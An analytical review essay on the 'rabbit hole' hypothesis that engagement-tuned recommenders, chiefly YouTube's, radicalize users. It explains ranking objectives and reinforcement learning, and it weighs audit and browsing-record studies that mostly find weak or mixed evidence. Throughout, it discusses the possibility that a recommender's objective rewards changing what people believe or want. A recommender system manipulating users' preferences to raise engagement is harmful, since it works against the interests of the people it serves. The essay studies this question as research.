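# The recommender rabbit hole: do engagement-maximizing algorithms radicalize users and change what they want?

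## What the hypothesis claims and how a recommender works

A recommender is software that predicts how a user will respond to many items and chooses which to show. YouTube, Instagram, Pinterest and most other large platforms use one, and companies have commonly tuned them for engagement, measured by behavior such as clicks, watch time, likes and comments. The rabbit-hole hypothesis holds that a recommender tuned for engagement leads users step by step to more extreme content, and that some users come to believe it. Critics have made this charge mainly against YouTube, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has used it as a leading example of an AI system that pursues the wrong goal.

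### The claim as it reached the public

The best-known statement of the idea is *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, a New York Times column by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2018). She reported that after she watched Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube to check some quotations, the site began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She then opened another account, watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and let the recommendations run. They soon led to videos about secret government agencies and an alleged American government plot behind the attacks of September 11. Videos about vegetarianism led to veganism, and videos about jogging led to ultramarathons. As the jogging example shows, her claim is that recommendations lead toward more intense versions of whatever the viewer started with, whether or not the subject is political.

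Tufekci attributed this to YouTube's business model. Google, which owns YouTube, sells attention to advertisers, so it makes more money when people watch longer, and its algorithm apparently recommended more extreme content than people began with because that kept them watching. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps refilling plates with sugary, fatty food. "Over time, our tastes adjust," she wrote, and the managers then reply that they only serve what people want. The comparison implies that YouTube changes what viewers want as well as what they are shown, but her evidence covered only the recommendations. It came from a handful of viewing sessions in which she judged for herself what counted as more extreme. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called the exercise unscientific, though he noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar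 conclusions. Tufekci conceded that good data was hard to find.

A year later, *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), by the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose, illustrated the theory with a profile of Caleb Cain, a liberal college dropout from West Virginia. In late 2014, broke and depressed, Cain was looking for help on YouTube when the site recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a talk show host who mixed life advice with attacks on feminism. Over the next two years Cain moved on to a circle of right-wing creators, and after the 2016 election to openly white nationalist channels. He watched nearly 4,000 videos in 2016, more than double the year before.

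Cain gave Roose his YouTube history of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches, which is far better evidence than memory alone. But the history starts in 2015, after the Molyneux recommendation, and it doesn't show what else was on the page or what Cain would have found without the recommendations. Roose also found Cain through a video in which Cain denounced the far right, so the case was selected for its outcome. Some of its details fit the hypothesis badly. Cain never accepted Holocaust denial or the idea of a white ethnostate, and he changed sides after watching left-wing creators who had learned to copy the style of right-wing YouTube and began appearing in his recommendations in 2018. YouTube officials told Roose that internal tests showed the opposite of a rabbit hole, with viewers of one extreme video getting more moderate recommendations on average, but they declined to share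 the data.

### From millions of videos to one page

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described how YouTube picks its suggestions in two stages, first gathering candidate videos and then ranking them. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) split the work of a large video recommender into four stages.

1. **Gathering candidates.** The catalog holds far too many videos to examine each one closely, so several quick models each nominate a short list. One method compares viewing histories. In YouTube's own example, if people who like the same tennis videos as you also enjoy jazz, you may get jazz, even if you have never played any.
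2. **Predicting responses.** A larger model estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to click, how long the user would watch after clicking, and other behaviors.
3. **Ranking.** A formula turns the predictions into one score. Many platforms use a weighted sum, $w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots$, where each $s$ is a predicted behavior and each $w$ is a weight that engineers tune. A company's priorities enter here, in the weights.
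4. **Re-ranking.** Further rules adjust the order, for instance so that the page does not fill up with near-copies of one video.

The user then acts on the recommendations or ignores them, and either response becomes training data. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube system in which new user activity reached the model in less than 24 hours.

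This creates a feedback loop with a known flaw. The model learns only from reactions to videos that earlier versions selected, so a video can keep being recommended simply because it was recommended before. Chen and colleagues call this a "rich get richer" effect. When they corrected for it, the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos rose nearly threefold. A recommender can therefore narrow or drift for reasons that have little to do with what viewers like, and engineers can partly correct this.

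### What YouTube has told the system to maximize

In 2008, by YouTube's account, the home page ranked videos by popularity. Personal recommendations followed, based on clicks, which were easy to game with misleading titles and thumbnails. So in 2012 YouTube added watch time as a signal. Views immediately fell by 20 percent, but YouTube kept the change, and total watch time grew. By 2016 engineers had designed the ranking model itself to estimate expected watch time. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* explains that the model learned from videos users had clicked or ignored, with the clicked ones labeled by minutes watched. This is the system behind Tufekci's experiment and most of Cain's viewing.

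Watch time is a flawed target because people regret some of it. YouTube began asking users to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime." Few people answer, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a prediction can be built into the target. The Google researchers tested this on a large commercial platform they do not name, where about 2 percent of users responded to surveys. Their system multiplied engagement by the predicted chance that the user was satisfied, and in the version that worked best, a chance below 0.75 cut the reward to zero. Over a month of live testing, satisfied engagement rose 0.23 percent and unsatisfying engagement fell 0.93 percent. Wu and colleagues, who do name YouTube, define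 its main reward as "user satisfaction on watches" and cite a 2021 version of this work for a similar measure.

Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, testified in a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," and the published research partly supports him. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports that the opposing lawyer pressed him on a goal from more than a decade ago, a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. Both men can be right, since they were talking about different years. But if YouTube's reward works like the one Christakopoulou and colleagues describe, it still includes engagement, now multiplied by a measure of satisfaction. Rewarding satisfaction doesn't rule out a rabbit hole either, since YouTube itself points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming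 the Earth is flat.

Recommenders also differ in how far ahead they optimize. A myopic recommender maximizes the response to the next item, while a long-horizon one maximizes the total response over many future items, and so may show something now because of what the user will watch later. Engineers usually build long-horizon recommenders with reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions bring the most reward over a whole sequence of steps. Myopic designs have been the norm. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), it is common in the industry to predict the chance of a brief engagement and show whatever scores highest. *RecoMind* (2025) describes moving an existing system to reinforcement learning as costly and risky.

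YouTube first made that move with a system known as Reinforce. Roose called it "a kind of long-term addiction machine," and quoted the Google researcher Minmin Chen telling a conference, "We can really lead the users toward a different state." A YouTube spokesman replied that the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by correcting a bias toward popular videos. The paper by Chen and colleagues partly supports both accounts. It sets out to maximize long-term reward, which the system added up over 4 to 10 hours, but it spends most of its length on correcting bias. Its largest gain, 0.85 percent more watch time, came from a better way of learning to recommend several videos at once. The old and new models in that test had the same reward and the same horizon, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of looking further ahead. The model was also only one of many that nominated candidate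 videos, and a separate model ranked them, a limit that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also stresses.

That limit no longer holds. The system that Wu and colleagues describe does the ranking, and YouTube launched it first on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. It tries to maximize a discounted sum of future rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. With a single objective, it orders videos by

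$$\frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}} \times (R_{\text{click}} - R_{\text{leave}})$$

Here $p_{\text{click}}$ and $p_{\text{leave}}$ are the chances that a user who reaches the video in the list clicks it or leaves the page, and $R_{\text{click}}$ and $R_{\text{leave}}$ are the total future rewards expected in each case. For example, if a video has a 10 percent chance of a click and a 10 percent chance that the user leaves, and a click would add 2 units of future reward, it scores 1. A second video with a 5 percent chance of a click and a 15 percent chance that the user leaves, but where a click would add 6 units, scores 1.5. The second video ranks higher even though users click it half as often.

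The effect appeared in live tests. When the engineers set the value of leaving to zero, reward from the watch page's own recommendations rose by 0.2 percent, but the main measure for the whole platform fell by 0.46 percent. The normal system therefore gives up a little reward on that page to gain more elsewhere.

Wu and colleagues give no value for $\gamma$, which sets how heavily the system weighs future rewards, but they train on records of what users did over the past few days and add up the rewards in them. If a user's political outlook changed over months, training could reward only the part of the change that showed within those days. YouTube's system is clearly not myopic, but nobody has described it planning across years of a person's life.

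### The 2019 change

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the site's rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were miracle cures, flat-Earth claims and blatant falsehoods about September 11. YouTube said the change would affect less than 1 percent of videos. These videos stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. Human evaluators rate sample videos, and YouTube trains a model to predict their ratings. It then demotes the videos the model classifies as borderline, even if they are engaging.

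By December the company had made more than 30 such changes. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reports that Americans' watch time of this material from recommendations of channels they did not subscribe to fell by an average of 70 percent between January and a four-week period in September and October 2019. The changes reached other countries later, and YouTube says the rollout reached every market in March 2021. Its stated goal is to keep views of borderline videos from such recommendations below 0.5 percent.

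The company produced these figures and defined the category they measure. The evaluators count intolerance as well as falsehood, but the figures do not show how far the demotion reached the political channels in Cain's history. The date of data collection also matters, because Tufekci's experiment and Cain's years on the far right both came before the 2019 changes. A study from 2020 that finds no rabbit hole cannot show that they were wrong about 2016, and a rabbit hole found in 2018 may since have disappeared. There is no exact date separating the old system from the new one, because the changes came in over months and YouTube also banned videos espousing neo-Nazism and white supremacy in June 2019.

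YouTube also disputes that extreme content increases engagement. When it demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, and it reports no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average. This is evidence against the crude version of the hypothesis, in which sensational content always gets more engagement. It is weaker evidence against the personalized version, because a video that puts off most people may still engage the few people the system has learned to show it to.

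### Rabbit holes, filter bubbles and four links

People often use "rabbit hole" to mean a filter bubble, in which recommendations mostly match what the user already likes and need not grow more extreme. YouTube viewers, for example, complained that watching one snickerdoodle recipe brought them endless cookie videos. In a rabbit hole, each step goes further in the same direction than the last. A committed white nationalist whose page is full of white nationalism is in a filter bubble. A remedy for one problem can worsen the other. According to Roose's sources, Google's researchers turned to reinforcement learning partly because users grew bored in their niches, and Roose worried that steering people out of a niche could also steer them toward the far right.

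The full hypothesis needs four things to be true:

1. The recommender offers items that grow more extreme as the user follows them.
2. People watch those items because the recommender offered them.
3. Watching changes what people believe or want.
4. The recommender's objective rewards that change.

A hypothetical viewer, Marta, watches running videos and the occasional political interview. After an interview about immigration, the site recommends an angry commentator and, a few clicks later, a channel that argues for an ethnically pure state. If she scrolls past that channel every time, her recommendations contain a rabbit hole that she hasn't gone down.

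Or she watches the video, but a friend had already sent her the link and she would have played it whatever was on her page. Her viewing record would look the same either way. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to find out what she would have watched with different recommendations.

Even if the recommendation did cause her to watch, she might still find the speaker ridiculous, argue in the comments and vote as before. Her viewing history would then resemble Cain's although her opinions had not changed, so hours spent on extreme channels are only a proxy for radicalization.

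Suppose Marta does come round to the speaker's view. If the recommender is myopic, her conversion is a side effect, because training gave credit for her next click and none for the change in her. That is still a fault, but not the one Russell describes. The objective rewards the change only if she then watches longer or gives higher ratings than before, and if training traces that gain back to the videos that converted her. If she loses interest in YouTube and moves to a forum, the reward falls and training discourages converting her. An objective could also favor converting her while a demotion rule like the one from 2019 keeps the videos off her page.

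## Does YouTube recommend more and more extreme videos?

What the recommender offers is the easiest of the four links to test from outside the company. In a study called an audit, a researcher opens a video, records what YouTube recommends beside it, follows one of the recommendations and records again. The first large audit, in 2019, also tracked millions of commenters, and the two parts of the study gave very different results.

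### Commenters who reached the Alt-right

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels, along with 72 million comments by almost 6 million people. They sorted most of the channels into three political groups:

- **Alt-right** (84 channels): white supremacists, including supporters of a white ethnostate.
- **Alt-lite** (112 channels): creators who deny being white supremacists but flirt with related ideas, such as the "Great Replacement."
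- **Intellectual Dark Web**, or I.D.W. (85 channels): academics and podcast hosts such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss subjects like race and I.Q. without necessarily endorsing extreme views.

The remaining 68 channels belonged to media outlets such as Vox and the Guardian and served as a comparison.

YouTube doesn't publish what individuals watch, but comments are public, so the researchers followed commenters from year to year. In 2017, 1,251,674 people commented on Alt-lite or I.D.W. videos and on nothing else in the collection. About half of them, 619,501, commented again in 2018, and 74,534 of those commented on at least one Alt-right video. That is 12 percent of those who returned, or 6 percent of the original group. Among people who had commented only on media channels in 2017, 3.6 percent of those who returned commented on an Alt-right video.

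Most of these people commented on only one or two Alt-right videos. Returning Alt-lite commenters were more likely to reach the Alt-right than I.D.W. commenters were, at 12.5 percent against 6.9 percent. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also found that roughly 40 percent of 2018's Alt-right commenters had once commented only on Alt-lite or I.D.W. videos. That figure is approximate because the shares for separate groups in the paper's appendix add up to more than 100 percent.

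The researchers call this strong evidence of radicalization, but the 12 percent is less striking than it looks. In 2018 about one comment in 18 across the whole collection was on an Alt-right video, so a person who left two comments at random would have had an 11 percent chance of commenting on at least one such video. The contrast with media commenters is better evidence, but the three political groups had many more highly active commenters than the media channels did, and people who comment more often are more likely to comment on any kind of video.

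People also moved the other way. In the appendix, of the 29,987 people who commented only on Alt-right videos in 2017 and returned in 2018, 45 percent commented on Alt-lite videos, 30 percent on I.D.W. videos and 54 percent on media videos. These rates are far above 12 percent, partly because the Alt-right channels were small and almost everything else in the collection was milder. In absolute numbers, more people moved toward the Alt-right, because many more started outside it. Neither comparison shows people leaving one group for another, since someone who comments on a new kind of channel may keep commenting on the old kind. The data fit an audience that increasingly watched all three groups, and some of those people may have become more extreme.

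Comments are also an imperfect proxy for belief. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) objected in *Algorithmic Extremism* that few viewers comment, noting that Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views and only ten thousand comments. They added that people may comment to provoke. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had checked 900 random comments from the three groups and found only five that criticized the video, which answers the worry about provocation fairly well. But regulars write many of the comments on any channel, and the sample can't show whether newcomers from milder channels were equally approving.

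Above all, researchers can't tell from a comment whether the commenter found the video through a recommendation. Creators in these groups often appeared together, so a viewer could also have heard of an extreme speaker on a milder show. For example, Rogan interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, and Benjamin debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer.

### Following recommendations at random

To examine the recommender itself, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recorded the related channels listed on each YouTube channel's page and the recommended videos listed beside each video between May and July 2019. From each set of recommendations, they built a map of links between channels, weighted by how often YouTube recommended one channel from another. A program then picked a starting channel, favoring popular ones, and followed five links at random. It did this 10,000 times for each kind of starting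 channel.

When the program followed related channels, about 4 percent of walks that began in the Alt-lite reached an Alt-right channel, as did 1.5 percent of those that began in the I.D.W. When it followed video recommendations, only about 0.05 percent of walks from the Alt-lite reached one, or one in 2,000. Even that figure overstates how often a real viewer clicking at random would do so, because more than 75 percent of the video recommendations led to channels outside the collection, and the researchers did not let the program follow them. A real viewer would usually have left these political channels at the first click.

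Milder moves were more common. A quarter of the walks that started from the I.D.W. reached an Alt-lite channel through related channels, and about 7 percent did so through recommended videos.

The difference between the two features matters because Tufekci's complaint was about recommended and autoplayed videos. Viewers see a list of related channels only after opening a channel's page. So the study that documented commenters' movement toward the Alt-right found almost no path there through video recommendations, the feature critics had blamed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they can't make bold claims about the algorithm. They recorded recommendations months after YouTube began demoting borderline videos, so the paths that commenters might have taken in 2016 or 2017 could already have closed. They also never logged in to an account, and the next dispute centered on that choice.

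### The claim that YouTube steers people away

In December 2019 Mark Ledwich, a software engineer, and Anna Zaitsev, a researcher at Berkeley, published a study that reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 816 channels, mostly ones with more than 10,000 subscribers and at least 30 percent of their content about politics or cultural commentary. Three people labeled the channels, using 18 tags such as "Conspiracy," "Partisan Left" and "White Identitarian." A program then visited the channels' videos every day without logging in and recorded the recommendations.

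Ledwich and Zaitsev wanted to know how often viewers saw each recommendation, a number that only YouTube has. They estimated these impressions from public data:

$$\text{impressions}_{A \to B} = \frac{\text{recommendations from } A \text{ to } B}{\text{all recommendations from } A} \times \text{views of } A \times 10$$

The 10 stands for the top ten recommendations beside a video. If video A has 1,000 views and one in 20 of its recorded recommendations is for video B, the formula gives 500 impressions. Adding up the impressions shows which groups of channels gain from recommendations and which lose. Ledwich and Zaitsev used the totals to test four claims.

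| Claim | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers of radical videos get more of the same | Partly supported | Recommendations often stayed within a category or close to it, but rarely did so for conspiracy and white identitarian channels |
| YouTube favors right-wing content | Not supported | Left-wing and centrist channels gained overall, and right-wing channels lost |
| YouTube exposes users to more extreme content than they would seek out | Not supported | Conspiracy and white identitarian channels received almost no recommendations |
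| YouTube leads mainstream and center-left viewers to the extreme right | Not supported | Fox News gained more than any other right-wing channel |

The clearest pattern in their data is that recommendations lead toward large news organizations. Of the recommendations on center and left mainstream channels, 51 percent led to other channels of the same kind, 18 percent to the Partisan Left, which includes CNN, and 11 percent to the Partisan Right, where most of the traffic went to Fox News. Independent creators were at a disadvantage whatever their politics, including those with socialist and social justice channels.

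Categories like these depend on judgment. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues classify Stefan Molyneux, whose self-help video started Cain's path, as Alt-lite, while Ledwich and Zaitsev classify him as a white identitarian. A recommendation from Molyneux to an Alt-right channel would therefore count as a step toward the extreme in the first study and as a recommendation of similarly extreme content in the second.

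The larger objection came from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who pointed out that the study included no users. A logged-out visitor with no history gets generic recommendations, while the rabbit-hole hypothesis is about what YouTube recommends after learning a person's tastes. "Whatever they measured, it's not radicalization," he wrote, in a thread quoted by Tubefilter (2019). After a year working on the subject with his students, he had concluded that outsiders had no good way to measure radicalization.

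Ledwich and Zaitsev had acknowledged the limitation but doubted that it mattered much, because they thought it would be strange for YouTube to apply vastly different criteria to people who log in. That argument is weak because the same criteria can produce different results once the system has a viewing history, which YouTube's own engineers describe as an input. Sancho McCann made this point in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"* and suggested a narrower conclusion, that YouTube doesn't promote radical content to people who are new to the site.

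Ledwich also replied that much of the research on the other side lacked personalized data too, according to CJR's *The YouTube 'radicalization engine' debate continues* (2020). This is true of the random walks by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, so a critic who rejects Ledwich's study for this reason should also give those walks little weight. The objection doesn't apply to the commenters, who were real people with their own feeds, though nobody recorded what those feeds contained. The shared flaw doesn't make either study's recommendations more informative about a viewer like Cain.

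McCann's narrower version still counts against part of the public story. By late 2019, a newcomer who opened a political video was much more likely to see recommendations for CNN or Fox News than for a white nationalist. Ledwich and Zaitsev went further, writing that the algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content, but their data could support this only for anonymous visitors. Zaitsev was more cautious in a remark quoted by Tubefilter: "We don't really claim that it does deradicalize."

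### Audits with a viewing history

Researchers can give a recommender a watch history by training sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users. The largest audit of this kind, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), used 100,000 of them. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded the account's home page and followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 steps, as autoplay would.

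They scored a video's politics by looking at the people who posted links to it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known figures on the left ($L$) and on the right ($R$) those people followed, and computed $(R - L)/(R + L)$. The score runs from −1 for very left to +1 for very right.

The home pages reflected what the accounts had watched. The top recommendation was a very-right video 65.5 percent of the time for very-right accounts, and a very-left one 58 percent of the time for very-left accounts. These accounts were in a partial filter bubble, since some recommendations came from the other side.

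Following the recommendations hardly changed the average score, which went from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts. For more moderate accounts, the average did not become more extreme.

These small numbers are weaker evidence against a rabbit hole than they seem. Haroon and colleagues averaged only the videos that matched the account's own category, and the very-right category starts at +0.6, so the average could not have moved far. The score also measures how partisan a video's audience is. A routine campaign speech that only Republicans share could score as high as a white nationalist's monologue, so a trail could go from one to the other without any change in the score.

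The study's second measure avoids this problem. It counts how often YouTube recommended any of 4,150 channels that earlier studies had placed in categories such as Alt-right, QAnon and Conspiracy. These "problematic" channels made up 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 percent at the tenth, after which the share declined. Of all the accounts, 36.1 percent received at least one such recommendation. The figure was 40 percent for very-right accounts and 32 percent for left and center ones.

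The doubling within ten steps fits the hypothesis, and it happened even though none of the accounts had trained on these channels. But the accounts received only about 90,000 recommendations for these channels in total, less than one each. The list of channels is also very broad. It draws on both 2019 studies and includes the I.D.W., religious conservatives and socialists, so a recommendation for Joe Rogan's podcast counted the same as one for a neo-Nazi's channel. The totals don't show how much of the increase came from truly extreme channels.

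Ledwich and Zaitsev later ran a personalized audit. According to Haroon and colleagues, it found moderate filter bubbles and, like their own study, more personalization on the home page than in the "up next" list. The lower personalization of the "up next" list makes it harder to dismiss every finding from logged-out data on that list, but neither 2019 study examined the home page.

A sock puppet account with a history of 100 videos is still a crude substitute for someone who has used YouTube for years. For *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2022), Brown, Bisbee and colleagues had 527 people log in to their own accounts in fall 2020. Each person clicked through 20 recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the third one, so that their own tastes didn't determine which recommendations they clicked. The team's summary for Brookings, *Echo chambers, rabbit holes,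 and ideological bias*, reports that 14 people, or about 3 percent, ended up with recommendations that were both extreme and narrow. On average, recommendations moved toward moderately conservative videos regardless of the person's politics.

The published version, *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2026), covers 1,639 people and lets some of them choose videos freely. Republicans got more conservative recommendations than other participants only when they chose for themselves. The researchers again found no general movement toward extremes. But each person took part in only one session, so the audit could not detect changes that build up over months of use.

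### Newer platforms, newer audits

Short-video feeds give the recommender more control because the next video starts playing without the viewer choosing it. Even so, recent evidence from these feeds resembles the evidence from regular YouTube videos. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) followed recommendations from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election, and the feed turned to entertainment and other unrelated material right after the first recommendation.

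The most detailed recent test is by Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They ran 68 accounts through American servers in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model checked whether each video matched the account's assigned interest, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked the matches and skipped the rest. In the main comparison, 32 accounts first watched videos on one side of a single topic, then used TikTok for about an hour a day over 15 days, when they also watched any cooking videos that came up.

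The results differed sharply by topic. Accounts interested in American politics soon got feeds that were 60 to 80 percent political, and that share held steady. Across eight accounts per topic, the researchers counted 5,117 videos on politics, 735 on the flat Earth, 126 on vaccines and only 6 on climate change. Accounts trained on anti-vaccine videos saw an average of two vaccine videos over the whole period. Flat-Earth videos increased at first, but cooking videos outnumbered them after five days.

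A simple rabbit hole would produce the opposite result for conspiracy theories, although the cooking videos gave TikTok an easy alternative that a committed conspiracy theorist might not watch. The political accounts were in a filter bubble where they mostly saw their own side, and the balance between left and right didn't shift over time. But Pecher and colleagues recorded only which side a video took, so a feed could have become more fiercely partisan without changing their numbers.

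Other audits measure which party a recommender favors, and their results conflict. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 sock-puppet experiments for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026). Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, according to PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*. The same team had found a left-leaning skew on YouTube in 2023, while Haroon and colleagues found a right-leaning one. A partisan skew could matter a great deal in an election, but it doesn't show that recommendations grow more extreme.

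The clearest recent sign that a recommender favors inflammatory content comes from X (formerly Twitter). Users there can also choose a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow, which gives researchers a baseline that YouTube's home page lacks. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,120 X accounts for 24 days in November 2024. AI agents with fixed political personalities ran the accounts, deciding what to like and whom to follow. X's algorithmic feed showed the accounts more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did. It also showed right-leaning accounts fewer left-leaning posts. This is good evidence that the algorithm amplified such posts beyond what the accounts would have seen from their follows alone. But the comparison doesn't show that the algorithmic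 feed gets worse as the user scrolls, because it could have been more toxic from the first day.

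## Do recommendations explain who watches extreme videos?

Sock puppets watch whatever their program selects, while real people ignore most of what a recommender offers. Haroon and colleagues acknowledged that they had no data on what real users click. To measure the effect of recommendations, researchers would need to know what the same people would have watched with different recommendations, or none. Nobody can observe that directly, so every study must use a substitute.

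*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a small simulation to show how much viewers' own choices can matter. The simulation had 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right, and the two extreme topics appealed strongly to only a few users. The recommender suggested videos that people with similar histories had watched. When new users clicked at random, as in many audits, they saw extreme videos more and more often. For users who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 percent to 17 percent over 20 steps. When users chose according to their tastes, they watched no more extreme content than they would have picked from the whole catalog without a recommender.

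The same algorithm therefore looked harmful in an audit and harmless in viewing records. The researchers compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that both kinds of study could be right about YouTube, but not that YouTube works this way. They also fixed every user's tastes in advance, so the simulated recommender could not change them.

### Four years of browsing records

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, a period that covers Tufekci's experiment and most of Cain's time on the far right. Besides the usual left-to-right groups, the researchers used an "anti-woke" group for channels that oppose progressive movements. This group includes most of the I.D.W.

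Far-right videos rose from 0.17 to 0.30 percent of all watch time. The far-right audience stayed small and made up a stable share of people who watched news on YouTube, which suggests that its members were watching more. But the share could also have stayed stable while some viewers left and new ones replaced them.

The researchers then looked for signs that recommendations were responsible, starting with the other websites people visited. Those who watched far-right videos also tended to visit far-right websites, as one would expect if they held far-right views before watching the videos. But the same correlation would appear if people discovered speakers on YouTube and then visited the speakers' websites.

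They also checked which page people had visited just before each far-right video. It was another YouTube video in 35.8 percent of cases, a site outside YouTube in 41.3 percent and the YouTube homepage in 7.9 percent. The remaining 15 percent came from search, channel pages and other parts of YouTube. An algorithm also fills the homepage, so recommendations could have led to as many as 44 percent of these views. The 41.3 percent from outside sites is an upper bound, because a person who checks email in another tab before returning to YouTube can seem to have come from the email.

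Even a perfect record of the page each viewer came from would not show what caused them to watch. A devoted fan may click on a favorite channel's new video on the homepage but would have searched for it anyway, so the referral figures overstate the recommender's influence. They understate it for a viewer who follows a link from a far-right forum that she joined only because YouTube had once recommended its founder's videos.

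On average, the share of far-right videos did not rise as a session went on, which is evidence against a rabbit hole that works within a single sitting. However, people who had just watched two to four far-right videos close together went on to watch more of them than others did. The records couldn't show whether these viewers had come to want more of the videos or YouTube had responded to the burst by recommending more.

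The data also leave out phones and tablets, which accounted for 60 percent of YouTube viewing by January 2018, according to company figures cited in *Right-Wing YouTube* (Munger and Phillips, 2022). Nor do they record recommendations that people saw but didn't click. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused far-right viewing, but say they cannot rule out the recommender as a cause.

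### What people saw and clicked in 2020

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded the recommendations that users ignored. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that logged the pages they opened and saved the recommendations beside each YouTube video. The researchers also had survey measures of hostile sexism and racial resentment from late 2018 for 851 of them.

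The study distinguished "alternative" channels, which include men's rights activists and the Intellectual Dark Web, from "extremist" channels, which include white supremacists and the Alt-right. During the study, 15.4 percent of participants watched at least one alternative video and 6.1 percent watched at least one extremist video. The Anti-Defamation League published an earlier version with different figures. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* repeats one of them, 9.2 percent for extremist channels, and counts that version among the studies that link the recommender to filter bubbles.

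Only 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels, and 1.7 percent accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on alternative channels. In this sample, 0.6 percent is about seven people, too few to show much about how heavy viewers in general find these channels.

Hostile sexism was the best predictor of who watched. The researchers' model predicted that a person with the lowest hostile sexism score would watch less than half a minute of alternative videos a week, and that a person with the highest score would watch 383 minutes, with a range of 76 to 1,933 minutes. Racial resentment also predicted viewing on its own, but not clearly once the model included hostile sexism.

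People already subscribed to a video's channel accounted for most views, with 61 percent for alternative videos and 55 percent for extremist ones. Including people who subscribed to another channel of the same type raises these figures to 93 and 85 percent. Outside sites led to 52 percent of alternative views and 47 percent of extremist views, only somewhat more than the 42 percent for mainstream media videos. Visits to fringe social networks such as Gab and 4chan came just before 9.3 percent of extremist views.

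Chen, Nyhan and colleagues also counted rabbit holes, which they defined as clicks that met four conditions. The table shows how many clicks were left after they applied each condition.

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video was on a more extreme type of channel than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
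| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1 percent of participants (margin of error 0.3 to 1.8 percent) reached an extremist video in this way, but 1 percent of American adults is more than two million people. The researchers call their result a lower bound. The count excludes clicks from the homepage, and it excludes a person's clicks on extremist videos after they subscribe to an extremist channel.

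Some of their other figures fit less well with the idea that YouTube mostly shows extreme videos to people who seek them out. Participants who subscribed to no extremist channel received 55 percent of the recommendations for extremist videos and accounted for 51 percent of the times someone followed one. Each of them rarely saw such a recommendation, but they far outnumbered the subscribers.

The researchers also report that 3.8 percent of referrals to extremist videos came from alternative videos, while 0.8 percent of referrals to alternative videos came from extremist ones. They take this as a sign that people rarely move to milder content. But participants watched nearly six times as many alternative videos as extremist ones, so the number of moves in each direction was roughly the same.

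Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, warned that the findings do not exonerate YouTube. He said in Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* that the company still hosts this material for free and is "funneling it to subscribers in ways that are of great concern." The data were also all collected after the 2019 changes.

### Bots that copy real people

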